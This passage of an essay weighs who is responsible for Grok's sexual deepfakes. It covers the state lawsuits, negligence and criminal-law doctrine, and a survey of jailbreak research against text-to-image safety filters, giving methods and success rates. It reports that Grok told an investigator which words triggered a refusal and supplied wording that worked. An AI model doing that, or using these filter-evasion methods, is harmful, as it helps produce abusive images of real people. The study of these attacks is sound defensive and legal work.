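These were the first suits over Grok's images by US states, though the City of Baltimore (2026) had sued under its own consumer law in March. Virginia first notified the companies of the alleged violations. Their representatives met state officials but declined to sign an agreement to comply, and in October the company warned investors that Virginia might sue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both states are suing SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to carry the xAI name. Popular AI compares the two complaints:

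| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Law | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Claims | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and concealed risks | The companies gave misleading safety assurances, failed to disclose known defects, and offered Grok without adequate safeguards |
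| Remedies sought | An order to stop, repayment to consumers, return of gains, penalties | A permanent order to stop, return of gains, penalties to be specified at trial |
| Highest penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Virginia's suit accuses the companies of dishonesty. They told the public that they had "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and the state says that both subscribers and free users relied on these promises. Under this theory the consumer is the wronged party, so it is harder to include someone whose photograph Grok altered but who never used X or Grok, although that person may have suffered most. The theory also ties the company's fault to its promises. If xAI had advertised Grok as having no protections, Virginia would have had a much weaker case, though the pictures would have been just as bad.

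Oregon makes the same complaint about the assurances, and it also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, roughly one so unfair that the law forbids it. This is much closer to the argument above because it concerns what the company built and released. If the claim succeeds, a developer could break Oregon law without having said anything false. The court would also have to decide what "adequate" means, a question Virginia can largely avoid by comparing the company's words with its conduct.

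The possible penalties depend on what a court counts as a violation. If ten misleading statements counted as ten violations, Virginia could collect at most $25,000. The state says devices with Virginia internet addresses downloaded the Grok app 986,624 times between January 2025 and September 2026. If every download counted, though that is unlikely, the limit would be about $2.5 billion. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. For people in photographs, the orders to stop may matter more than the money, since a judge could require changes that also protect people outside the two states.

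Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* points out that much of the evidence comes from journalists. The states will therefore have to prove in court what reporters have described. In its own tests shortly before filing, Virginia found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs into sexualised ones without asking about consent. When Grok refused an investigator's request, it identified the words that had caused the refusal and supplied new wording that worked. Virginia also examined the more than 135,000 reports that xAI sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between September and December 2025. The state says police could not at first use over 90% of them, because xAI left out basic details about the user until the center stepped in. This weakens xAI's usual argument that the number of its reports proves its diligence,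 at least for those months.

The company answered the suits the day they were filed, in a post by X's safety team. It said that both services ban sexual material showing minors and non-consensual explicit pictures of real people, and that anyone who tried to make such pictures had deliberately broken the terms and worked around the safeguards. It also said that it had quickly strengthened its protections when some users found ways to misuse the tool. The company says it screens every prompt before making an image and every image afterwards (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

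Some users surely did work around the safeguards, as xAI says and as its suits against two of them allege. But that reply doesn't fit the plain requests of December and January well. If xAI screened those requests and pictures too, then either its rules allowed them and users evaded nothing, or its screening missed undisguised requests. If the full screening came later, xAI released the editing tools to everyone without it. In each case, xAI made a decision that it has to defend.

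### When a careful developer still fails

Grok is an easy case for people who blame developers. Their argument is less clearly right when the developer took reasonable care and a determined attacker succeeded anyway. Such cases will be common. The law-journal article *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) noted that people could get past the filters on even well-protected image generators with enough effort. OpenAI's version 2.5 still produced prohibited pictures for about 1% of the prompts the company wrote to elicit them.

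Foresight can't decide these cases. Every developer now knows that somebody will eventually get through, so if foreseeing a failure were enough, every developer would be to blame for every prohibited picture, however hard it had tried. The premise that separates careful developers from careless ones is the one about reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way of testing it in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

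B < P × L

Economists later applied Hand's test to each further precaution, comparing its cost with the additional harm it would prevent. Suppose that refusing to undress people in uploaded photographs would cost a developer $2 million a year in lost customers and prevent 10,000 abusive pictures, each doing $5,000 of harm. The rule would prevent $50 million of harm, so leaving it out is careless. Having a person review every edit would then cost $300 million and prevent 200 more pictures, or $1 million of harm. Under the test, the developer may leave out this review and is not to blame for those 200 pictures.

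The answer depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to the harm. At $2 million per picture, the 200 pictures amount to $400 million in harm, and reasonable care requires the reviewers. Many people would assign a very high value to the harm from a sexual image of a child, or refuse to put a dollar figure on it. So the same safeguard can amount to reasonable care for swimwear edits of adults and fall short when the pictures are of children.

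If the developer has done all that the test requires, the premise about reasonable cost is false, so the argument for blaming the developer fails. The user alone is then to blame for the 200 pictures. The developer still has a duty to fix the weakness, since it controls the system and now knows about the problem. There is also an argument for making it pay the victims, because they did not choose the risk and the user often can't compensate them. Paying the 200 victims $5,000 each would cost a service with ten million subscribers ten cents a subscriber. Critics of this approach, called strict liability, reply that it makes a company pay for a crime it did everything reasonable to prevent. A developer might also respond by banning all edits of photographs of people, which would harm everyone who uses them innocently. The critics' reply has some force, but it concerns the best way to share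 a loss that someone has to bear in any case.

Reasonable care also continues after release. A developer may have done nothing wrong when someone first finds a workaround, but if the method circulates and the developer leaves it open, later users are exploiting a known fault. Virginia alleges that this happened with Grok, where users openly traded jailbreaks and the companies did not promptly act on them. Musk, however, said in January that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". A user who gets a working jailbreak from Grok itself, as Virginia's investigator did, doesn't need to be determined to get past the safeguards.

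xAI presumably has the records that would show how often its defence applies. For each prohibited picture, the company could check whether the same account had received a refusal shortly before and then reworded the request. A high share would support its claim that users deliberately evaded its protections. A low share would mean that most of them simply asked.

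## The view that responsibility follows control and knowledge

Defenders of the middle position hold that each party answers for what it controlled and for what it knew or should have known. If xAI's records showed that users got some pictures simply by asking and others only after thirty rewordings, someone with this view could blame the company for the first kind and only the users for the second. Defenders have no general answer to who is responsible for a jailbreak, because control and knowledge differ from case to case.

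Several companies may have some control over a single picture. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the production of generative AI into eight stages, from the original creative works to the adjustments a company makes after launch. One company may train a model, a second may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of pictures), and a third may offer it to the public. They wrote about copyright and decline to say who should be liable, but their list also helps with other harms because it shows where somebody could have acted differently.

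Knowledge comes in degrees. A company may want users to make abusive pictures. It may know that a particular user is making them, or only that some users do. Or it may not know, though it would have found out through reasonable testing. Serious crimes usually require one of the higher degrees, while negligence, the legal term for carelessness that harms someone, can apply even at the lowest. Reasonable testing has to go beyond the popular tests, since Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, found that these cover bias and toxic language thoroughly but include little on deepfakes. A developer could score well on them and still not know how its system responds when a user asks for a deepfake of a stranger.

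### The provider's position under German criminal law

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to work through these factors. It examines when someone who makes a model available commits a crime under German law because a user produces child sexual abuse material with it. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed the same scenarios separately, then settled their differences in discussions with the computer scientists on the team.

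German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the provider in these scenarios is a person, such as an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. The user who requests the material is the main offender. The provider can be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted intentionally, since negligence is not enough. Intent includes what German lawyers call conditional intent, which means recognising that a crime may follow and accepting that risk.

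In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that makes realistic pictures. The terms of use don't mention abuse material. The provider applied state-of-the-art safeguards against it during training but has no connection to the model after release, so it can't see requests, store pictures, help users share them or sell them. If the user makes abuse material with the model, the user commits the offence, but the provider probably does not, because good safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates.

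Mojica-Hanke and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the provider's risk of liability |
|---|---|
| Someone else modifies the model and releases the new version | Moves mainly to that person, though the original developer may still be liable |
| The model specialises in pictures of people, or of furniture | None by itself |
| The stated purpose includes nudity | Rises, because this helps to prove intent |
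| The stated purpose is abuse material | Rises sharply, because the intent is clear |
| The model makes only drawings or cartoons | Falls, but remains if users intend to spread them |
| The provider runs the model as an online service | Can go either way, because the provider gains both the means to prevent misuse and more knowledge of it |
| The terms of use forbid abuse material | Does not fall, and may rise |
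| Safeguards are outdated or missing | Rises, because this suggests that the provider accepted the risk |
| The service stores requests and pictures | Unchanged until the provider learns of illegal material, then rises if the provider doesn't promptly remove or block it |
| Users can share results through the service | Rises if the provider knows that they share illegal material and allows it |
| The provider sells users' requests and pictures | Rises sharply if the provider knows what they contain, since the provider may become a main offender for distributing them |

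Moving the servers abroad gives a provider little protection from German law, which can apply when the user acts in Germany and, for this offence, even when everything happens outside Germany.

The finding about terms of use is the most surprising, since the companies that sue their users rely heavily on such terms. Under the German analysis, a breach of the terms matters only between the company and the user. A ban on abuse material may even help a prosecutor, because it suggests that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The inference of foresight is sound, but the ban adds little evidence for it, since every developer now foresees this misuse. The inference of acceptance is weak, because a provider who enforces a ban has shown some unwillingness to accept what it prohibits.

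Safeguards must also be state of the art when the user gains access to the model. For an online service, this means at every request. For a download, it means on the day the user downloads the files, even if the provider published them years earlier. If a researcher posts a model in 2024 with the best safeguards then available and someone downloads it in 2027, the model must meet the 2027 standard, even if the files are in a permanent archive that nobody can change. This is a heavy burden for people who publish models for free.

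Partly for this reason, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to keep models on their own servers. A cynical provider might release the files to avoid learning how they are used, but that wouldn't guarantee protection from liability, because technically experienced people can hardly claim they trusted that nobody would misuse an image generator. A provider who learns of illegal material and rejects countermeasures as too expensive may worsen its legal position, since the decision could itself count as evidence. Learned Hand's test, by contrast, lets a company leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

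These conclusions are the team's interpretation of the statutes, and the team acknowledges that other experts may disagree. In January 2026 it knew of no pending German case against a provider of generative AI, and a conviction would need a prosecutor and judges who share its interpretation. A loose precedent dates from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached abuse material through the service. A higher court overturned the ruling. The analysis covers only material depicting children, so it does not settle who is criminally liable for a sexual picture of an adult.

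### What a jailbreak does to the developer's fault

A jailbreak makes it harder to prove that the developer intended the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies mainly UK law to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer that installed safeguards can say it never intended a crime that a user committed by defeating them. The remaining question is negligence, and a developer that foresaw the crime but installed no safeguards could be negligent.

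Even then, Krook doubts that criminal courts would readily convict, because common-law judges are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. One exception covers a person in a car who could have controlled the driver and didn't. Krook argues that this doesn't fit AI developers, who aren't present when a user types a request. That argument is less convincing for an online image generator, because the company's safeguards give it a chance to intervene on every request.

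Civil claims for compensation also depend on who caused the harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) discusses American law and mostly generated text. In one of its scenarios, someone finds an elaborate jailbreak for a chatbot and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. A court might treat that person's conduct as a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier party of liability. The more someone changes the system through elaborate prompting or fine-tuning, the more sense it makes to hold them liable. A victim suing for negligence could still argue that the company should have taken better precautions against such manipulation.

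Krook would restrict the corresponding defence in English law to sophisticated jailbreaks. A developer using it would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and perhaps that the developer's safeguards were sufficient. Otherwise a company could install a weak filter and blame whoever got past it. Under this approach, the skill an attack takes can decide whether the developer is liable, though it barely mattered to the argument for blaming users.

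Henderson and colleagues also ask how much of the harmful content came from the user. They imagine four prompts that lead a chatbot to write that a man named Brian Lee committed a robbery. One asks for information about him, and another asks which crimes he has committed. In these cases the company's system probably made the false accusation. A third prompt asks for facts to support the claim that he committed a particular robbery, which is harder to classify. The last asks for a story about a robber with that name, so the user knows that the text is fiction, and anyone who passes it off as true is to blame for the lie.

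Someone who uploads a photograph and asks for a sexual version resembles the user who wanted a story, because both know the result is false. But the story doesn't damage Brian Lee's reputation until the user shows it to someone as fact, whereas many people would say that a sexual picture wrongs the person in it as soon as it exists. If they are right, the company has helped to commit the wrong by generating the picture.

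### How much a company has to know

American law often requires more knowledge than the German analysis does. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack by the Islamic State. The companies knew in general that the group used their services, but the victims' families could not show that the companies were closely enough connected to the attack. Henderson and colleagues infer that a company probably doesn't aid and abet a crime merely by knowing that its model sometimes gives criminals useful advice. A developer who knows that some users bypass its safeguards and does little about it could therefore be an accomplice in Germany but not in the United States.

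This standard can reward ignorance. A company that examines and corrects its model's failures creates evidence that it knew about them, while a company that never looks can say it didn't know. Henderson and colleagues would therefore have courts in lawsuits over an AI system's false statements ask whether the company used standard practices for reducing the risk, instead of what it knew. Companies that followed an agreed set of best practices would be safe from liability.

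The proposal deals with defamation, but it would suit image generators well because a court can examine a prompt filter without reconstructing what anybody at the company was thinking. The proposal's weakness is that the industry might set the standard too low. English negligence law already addresses this problem, and Krook applies it to developers. Professionals can defend themselves by showing that they followed a practice that responsible colleagues accept, but the practice must withstand logical scrutiny. If every developer let users digitally undress strangers in photographs, that shared practice would not be a sufficient defence.

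### The rule from the Grokster case

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that selling video recorders did not make Sony liable for customers who copied films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. This is close to the argument that the maker of a general-purpose tool isn't responsible for its misuse. However, a company may still be responsible for misuse that it encourages.

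The Court limited that protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software that had lawful uses but was used mostly to exchange copyrighted music and films. The Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting illegal copying, and shows that aim by its words or other active steps, is liable for the resulting copying. As evidence of that aim, the Court cited the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for illegal copying. It also cited their failure to try to filter copyrighted files and the fact that they earned more from advertising as use increased, but it said a missing filter would not be enough by itself.

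This rule comes from copyright law, so a court would have to decide whether to extend it to privacy. If courts applied it to non-consensual intimate images, the easiest target would be an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs. Lawful uses, such as editing landscapes, would not protect the app's operator. A general image generator with weak safeguards would be a harder case, because the victim would need evidence that the developer encouraged the abuse. Virginia alleges that Musk pressed staff to loosen Grok's restrictions and that the tool had a preset designed for nudity, and evidence of that kind would matter. xAI would point to its public ban on non-consensual images, and nude images of consenting adults or imaginary people are lawful.

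Lee and colleagues point out that a general model may have many lawful uses while a fine-tuned version has mostly unlawful ones. The person who fine-tunes a model has some control over whether it produces unlawful results. If the fine-tuning taught the model to produce them, that person is mostly responsible. But if the original model could already produce them, its developer is also partly responsible.

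### One picture made in three ways

Suppose a man has a photograph of a colleague, taken on an office hike, and wants a sexual picture of her. He gets the same picture in each of the following cases, so the harm to her is the same.

In the first case, he uploads the photograph to an online service and plainly asks for the picture, which the service makes. He chose the victim and the result, and is to blame for both. The company controlled every step between the request and the picture, and after the Grok scandal it can't say that such a request was unforeseeable. Nobody defeated a safeguard, so the company has no superseding cause and only a weak defence against a claim of negligence. The German reasoning applies only by analogy, because the picture shows an adult, but under it the lack of a working safeguard at the time of the request would suggest that the provider accepted the risk. Under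 the *Grokster* rule, the company would still escape liability unless it had promoted this use.

In the second case, the service refuses him. He spends a week trying disguised wordings and finds one, unknown to the company, that gets past both the prompt filter and the image checker. The refusals make it hard to argue that the company intended or accepted the result, and its superseding-cause argument is at its strongest here. It may still have been negligent. If it could have blocked every edit that undresses a person in an uploaded photograph, however the request was worded, his disguised wording would not have worked. Its logs might also have recorded one account submitting the same woman's photograph forty times in a week. Once the company learns of the method, its position toward the next victim is much closer to its position in the first case.

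In the third case, he downloads an open-weight model, deletes the image checker and makes the picture at home. The developer never sees the request and can't stop it. But it did control the model it released, including the explicit pictures in the training data and its choice of a safeguard that anyone could delete. Under the German analysis, the safeguards have to be state of the art on the day of the download. A court would have to decide whether a removable checker meets that standard when the developer could also have filtered the training data. A victim suing for negligence could make a similar argument, but the developer would have a strong reply, because the man chose to remove the safeguard.

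The third case changes if he downloads a version that someone else has stripped of its safeguards, fine-tuned on pornography and offered for undressing people. The person who altered and offered it then bears much of the responsibility, and the original developer is one step further from the harm. Both the German analysis and the *Grokster* rule support holding responsible whoever modified the model and promoted it for this purpose.

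The man's blame hardly changes between the cases, while the company's falls considerably.

### Whether the victim gets paid

Critics object that dividing responsibility can leave the victim without compensation. The user may be anonymous, abroad or poor. The developer blames the user, and the person who fine-tuned the model blames the developer. Henderson and colleagues warn that under existing rules about knowledge and intent, nobody may be liable for some harmful AI speech. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms caused by machines for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

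Krook examines four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in one of the 20 outcomes. In ten more, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party isn't liable. These numbers make the gap in liability look wider than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable under current law. The one clearly liable party is a user who deliberately commits a crime with the agent's help, and most people who jailbreak image generators to get pictures of real people are in a similar position. The gap for their victims is mainly practical, since a victim may have a good claim against somebody who can't be found or has no money.

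The usual reply is joint and several liability, under which several parties can each be liable for the whole loss. Suppose a court values the colleague's loss at $200,000 and finds the man 75% at fault and the company 25%, but he has only $10,000. If each party owes only its own share, she receives $10,000 from him and $50,000 from the company, and loses the remaining $140,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $200,000. The company pays $190,000 of it and can try to recover $140,000 from him, so the company bears the risk that he can't pay.

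Companies object that a party with a quarter of the fault may end up paying almost everything, and many American states have limited the rule for this reason. Supporters reply that without the rule, the victim bears the loss despite having no fault. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, supported full liability for a similar situation in its 2000 summary of the law on dividing damages. Under its approach, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. The landlord who neglected security in *Kline* is an example, and a developer who neglected its safeguards could be another.

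The reply works only if the company is liable for something. If it took reasonable care against the skilled jailbreak, or if the man removed the safeguards from a properly released model, her only claim may be against him. Krook proposes new duties. Users would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and knowingly bypassing safeguards would be an offence. Developers would be responsible for poor safety systems even if no single employee intended harm, and strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Krook concedes that a jailbreaking offence could catch researchers who test safeguards. These proposals would do little for the colleague, since convicting the man would not in itself compensate her, and one abusive picture is unlikely to count as a risk to society. To guarantee that she is paid, a legislature would have to make developers liable without fault for harm to individuals,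 or set up a fund for victims.

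## How much skill a jailbreak takes

People who blame users often compare a jailbreak to a break-in, and the comparison fits better when the attack takes more effort. Someone who spends weeks writing software to defeat an image generator's safeguards is clearly overcoming an obstacle, while someone who gets the same picture by changing a few words in an ordinary request is much closer to using a weak product normally.

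The dispute about skill is mostly about the developer's responsibility, since users act deliberately even when a jailbreak is easy. Krook's proposed defence for developers, for example, would cover only sophisticated attacks.

An attack may require a copy of the model's files, hundreds of tries, special software or only a good idea. Even if a research team needed months to invent it, someone else may be able to copy it in a minute.

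### A weakness that most attacks share

Most attacks exploit the discrepancy between how the prompt filter and the generator read a request. *Mind the Gap* defines it precisely. Let x be the original request, x′ a reworded version, and c something the picture should show, such as a dragon. A_F(x, c) is how readily the filter recognises c in the request, and A_G(x, c) is how readily the generator does. A rewording exploits the discrepancy when

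A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

A successful jailbreak makes the filter much less likely to recognize what is being requested, while the generator still recognizes it about as well as before. The child who asked for a winged lizard instead of a dragon met both conditions. Random letters would meet only the first, so the generator wouldn't draw a dragon.

The paper traces the discrepancy to two differences. Some filters discard any word missing from their vocabulary, while the generator's text encoder breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments and keeps part of its meaning. Filters built on language models interpret the whole sentence, including words such as "not", while the text encoder treats a sentence more like a collection of words. A filter of this kind that blocks dragons would pass a request for a castle without a dragon, but the generator may draw the dragon anyway.

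The researchers tested a program that disguises requests for prohibited pictures. They gave it 150 requests, of which 120 were sexual and 30 covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and false depictions. They attacked six systems, made by combining each of two prompt filters, a trained classifier and a language model, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The program disguised each request without contacting any of the six. An attack succeeded if the filter let the request through and a machine detector judged at least one of four pictures unsafe. The average success rate across the six systems was 29.2% according to one detector and 33.3% according to another. The best earlier method scored about 8 percentage points lower on the first detector and 12 points lower on the second.

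The filters let through 62% of the disguised requests on average, and about half of those that passed produced no picture the detectors counted as unsafe. An earlier method called DACA got more requests past the language-model filter than the new one, 59% against 49%, but at most 17% of its requests led to an unsafe picture. Disguising a request often removes the meaning the attacker wanted to keep. A paper that reports only how many requests pass a filter therefore overstates the danger.

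The classifier let through 75% of the new method's requests, so the language model was the harder of the two to pass. The six systems had no image checker, which makes them easier targets than a well-protected service. The researchers also tried a smaller sample on OpenAI's GPT-image-2, whose safeguards they did not know. Of these requests, 93% passed, and 27% or 40% succeeded, depending on the detector. The reported percentages fit a sample of 45 requests, which would mean 12 or 18 successes. The results include no undisguised requests for comparison, so some of the disguised requests might have worked without the disguise.

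*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) offers separate evidence for the same weakness. Its program repeatedly rewrote requests, which moved them from the unsafe region to the safe one in the filter's representation but hardly moved them in the generator's. The share that passed the strongest language-model filter rose from 8.9% to 99.0%, and the pictures matched the original requests slightly better than before. The final pass rate is about twice what *Mind the Gap* achieved against its language-model filter, but the filters were different, and only this program could use the filter's responses to improve each rewrite.

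### Three families of attack

Much of what an attack demands depends on whether the attacker can learn from the service's responses, and on who or what does the rewording. The methods fall roughly into three families:

| | Rewording in ordinary language | Automated search | Attacks prepared on public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An account | An account | Public models to practise on, and an account for the final request |
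| Tries against the service | A few | Many | As few as one |
| Tools | None | Software that adjusts the request after each reply | Software, and enough computing power to run the public models |
| Safeguard that fails | The prompt filter, because the wording looks innocent | The prompt filter, and any account monitoring that should notice repeated refusals | The prompt filter, before account monitoring has anything to notice |

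If the service has an image checker, that must also fail in every family before the user receives the picture.

### Rewording in ordinary language

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) describes five ways to reword a prohibited request. Most of them give the subject a setting or purpose that makes it look legitimate, such as art or health education. The attacker needs an account and some imagination, but no software or knowledge of how the system works.

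The paper's best-known result is a success rate of 74.47%. It comes from an old open-weight version of Stable Diffusion, the most successful kind of rewording and the most favourable of three detectors, and it counts a request as a success if any one of four pictures is unsafe. With a single picture per request, the rate was 54.95%. If each picture had that chance independently, about 96% of requests would have produced at least one unsafe picture in four, so the successes seem to cluster in certain requests, as they did in the dragon test.

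On the same measure, the automated attack by Lyu and colleagues reached 83.90%. Plain rewording came within ten points of that, which is the paper's best evidence that special tools add fairly little against a weak target. But the least successful kind of rewording reached only 43.38%, so the wording mattered more than whether a person or a program carried out the attack.

Results on commercial systems bear more directly on responsibility. Mustafa and colleagues tried each kind of rewording on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and report success rates between 49.33% and 74.00%. Grok's ranged from 54.00% to 73.67%. They say each rate is based on 150 attempts, but four of the 20 rates, including Grok's highest, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150. All 20 would be possible with 300 attempts. With 150 attempts, chance alone could move a rate near 70% by about seven points in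 either direction, so most of the differences between the four companies are too small to mean much.

The results also lack a comparison with plain requests, so they don't show whether the rewording was necessary. A service might have drawn the same picture for anyone who asked, which is a serious possibility for Grok given what happened in the winter of 2025–26. Some of the successes may also be pictures that the rules allow. For example, a nudity detector may flag a marble statue, which a developer could reasonably permit.

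Mustafa and colleagues conclude that everyday users could carry out these attacks. This is plausible, since the finished requests are ordinary sentences. But the researchers wrote the requests themselves, and people who study safeguards have a good idea of what might work. A better test would give beginners an account and an hour, then count how many succeed.

### Political images in several languages

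In *PC²*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) compare their attack with plain requests. They wrote 240 requests for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in scenes that could serve as propaganda, such as a politician holding an extremist flag. In November 2025 they submitted the requests through ChatGPT's website, using three language models that passed requests to the same image generator. The safeguards blocked all 240 when they were written in plain English.

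The researchers' software then replaced names and symbols with descriptions that still identified them, and put different parts of each request into different languages. With these changes, 86.25% of the requests succeeded through GPT-4o, 68.33% through GPT-5 and 76.25% through GPT-5.1. A politician and a flag may each be acceptable separately, so the filter has to recognise the connection between them. It often failed to do so when the two descriptions were in different languages. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reported the findings in January 2026.

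People judged these pictures, which is better than relying on detectors designed mostly to find nudity and violence. A picture counted only if it kept the political meaning and showed the right person. Five annotators first practised on shared examples and reached an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then divided up the pictures to be scored, so only one person judged each.

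Older attacks rarely succeeded when the image had to show a particular person. On the 121 requests that involved an object or gesture, three earlier methods succeeded 0%, 4.96% and 8.26% of the time through GPT-4o, compared with 87.60% for the new one. The earlier methods replace a forbidden subject with something similar, which works for a generic violent scene but turns a particular politician into an anonymous man in a suit. Someone who uploads a photograph of a colleague has much less trouble with this, because the photograph already identifies the colleague.

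Anyone could paste the attack's finished request into a website, but producing it took a 1,484-line program that compared candidate translations in 72 languages, and the team adjusted the program for each model. When the program picked languages at random, the success rate fell to between 25% and 32%. That version still used descriptions written by the software, so the result doesn't show how well a person working by hand would do.

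The chat model occasionally made the attack easier by answering a disguised request with several suggestions for a picture. The researchers then told it to go ahead with one of them, which usually worked. Accepting a suggestion from the company's own system is hardly a jailbreak in itself, though the user did write the disguised request that led to it.

Choi and colleagues also submitted the 240 plain requests, which had all failed on another company's service, to Google's Nano-Banana Pro. It made pictures for 76.67% of them, and disguising the requests raised this to 85.42%. Google may allow some of these scenes, in which case those pictures are not safeguard failures. But if its rules forbid them, about nine in ten of the successful pictures needed no jailbreak.

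These results are for systems from late 2025. OpenAI has since replaced the image generator that the researchers tested, and the paper's proposed defences cut the success rate through GPT-4o to about 12%.

### Automated search

Before 2023, people testing an image generator's safeguards mostly wrote disguised requests by hand. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced what they call the first automated framework for doing this. When a safeguard blocks a request, their program changes some of the words and tries again. It chooses the changes using reinforcement learning, which favours choices that have earned a reward before.

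*SneakyPrompt* got past every safeguard its creators tested, including the undisclosed one on OpenAI's DALL·E 2, though they acknowledged that the success rate there was fairly low. One of them, the computer scientist Yinzhi Cao, said the systems were "just not doing enough to block NSFW content" (not safe for work), according to Technology Networks' *Nonsense Prompts Trick AIs Into Producing NSFW Images*. A developer could argue from the same result that the safeguards were doing enough, since the attack required a purpose-built program and repeated tries. Both conclusions are reasonable for 2023, but the developer's becomes weaker once others can use the program.

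Later methods changed what the program learns from. Zheng and colleagues wanted the search to aim directly at the attacker's real goal, a harmful picture that gets past the safeguards. Their 2026 program, JANUS, gives each wording p the reward

R(p) = C(p, M(p)) × S(M(p)) − log p_α(p)

C is again the safeguards' verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a block) and S is the harmfulness score, so the first part of the formula is zero for a blocked request or a harmless picture. The last part rewards wordings that the program has seldom tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one idea. The program needs only the service's replies and a public tool for scoring the pictures.

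The number α sets the balance between a blunt version of the request and a cleaned-up one. A higher α makes requests more explicit, so the filter catches more of them, while a lower α lets more through but produces tamer pictures. Every attacker faces this trade-off, and JANUS adjusts α as it goes.

Zheng and colleagues tested JANUS on 200 requests that real users had written, and counted an attack as successful if any of eight pictures was unsafe. The success rate was 43.15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo but only 3.39% on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's generator from 2023. The gap begins at the first safeguard, the text filter. The filter attached to Stable Diffusion let through 94.25% of the disguised requests, while OpenAI's let through 12.98%. When only one picture was generated per request, no attack on DALL·E 3 succeeded. The 3.39% figure is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of different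 designs lists a rate of 1.39% for the full method on DALL·E 3. Either figure suggests that a commercial service can be hard to jailbreak even with an automated attack.

Two other 2026 papers say that earlier programs got too little information from each failure. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* says those programs detected only whether an attempt had worked, not which safeguard had stopped it, and presents a program that uses feedback about each safeguard. The program in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* distinguishes an outright refusal from other responses, such as a toned-down result, and adapts to each. OpenAI's error messages, which distinguish blocked inputs from blocked outputs, contain the kind of information these programs use.

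Search is risky on a commercial service, since every failed try reaches the company. In *MPDA*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can make only a limited number of requests, because services flag and close accounts that often break the rules. Their program combines text with a picture, and they report that it got past safeguards 93% of the time on average, on systems that included Midjourney. Getting past the safeguards doesn't always mean getting the intended picture.

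Repeated refusals count against both the user and the company, because they show the user's intent and the company has a record of them while the attack is still under way. A developer that says a user needed 300 tries to defeat its safeguards will have to explain why it didn't stop the user after the first 100.

### Attacks prepared on public models

An attacker can avoid leaving such a record by practising on public filters and text encoders. These resemble the ones companies use, so a wording that fools several of them may also fool a filter the attacker has never contacted. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that works this way, and so does *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In the second paper, the researchers trained a language model to write disguised requests, and it could then produce new ones without repeated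 tries against the target. They tested it on three sets of unsafe requests and against five kinds of safeguard. It did better than other methods that never contact the target, and it also improved the methods that do.

Preparing an attack takes more technical knowledge than rewording a request by hand. The attacker has to choose public models, run them and combine their scores, without knowing what the target uses. The choice of models matters. In *Mind the Gap*, an attack prepared against a classifier alone did well against a classifier but very poorly against a language-model filter. An attack prepared against a language model alone had the reverse problem. Preparing against both gave more consistent results but lost some of the best ones.

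A request written using one model can also lose its meaning when sent to another. MMA-Diffusion, an older method, relies on the internal calculations of a model the attacker can download. In the *Mind the Gap* test, all its requests got past GPT-image-2's safeguards, but one detector found nothing unsafe among the first pictures and the other flagged about 13%.

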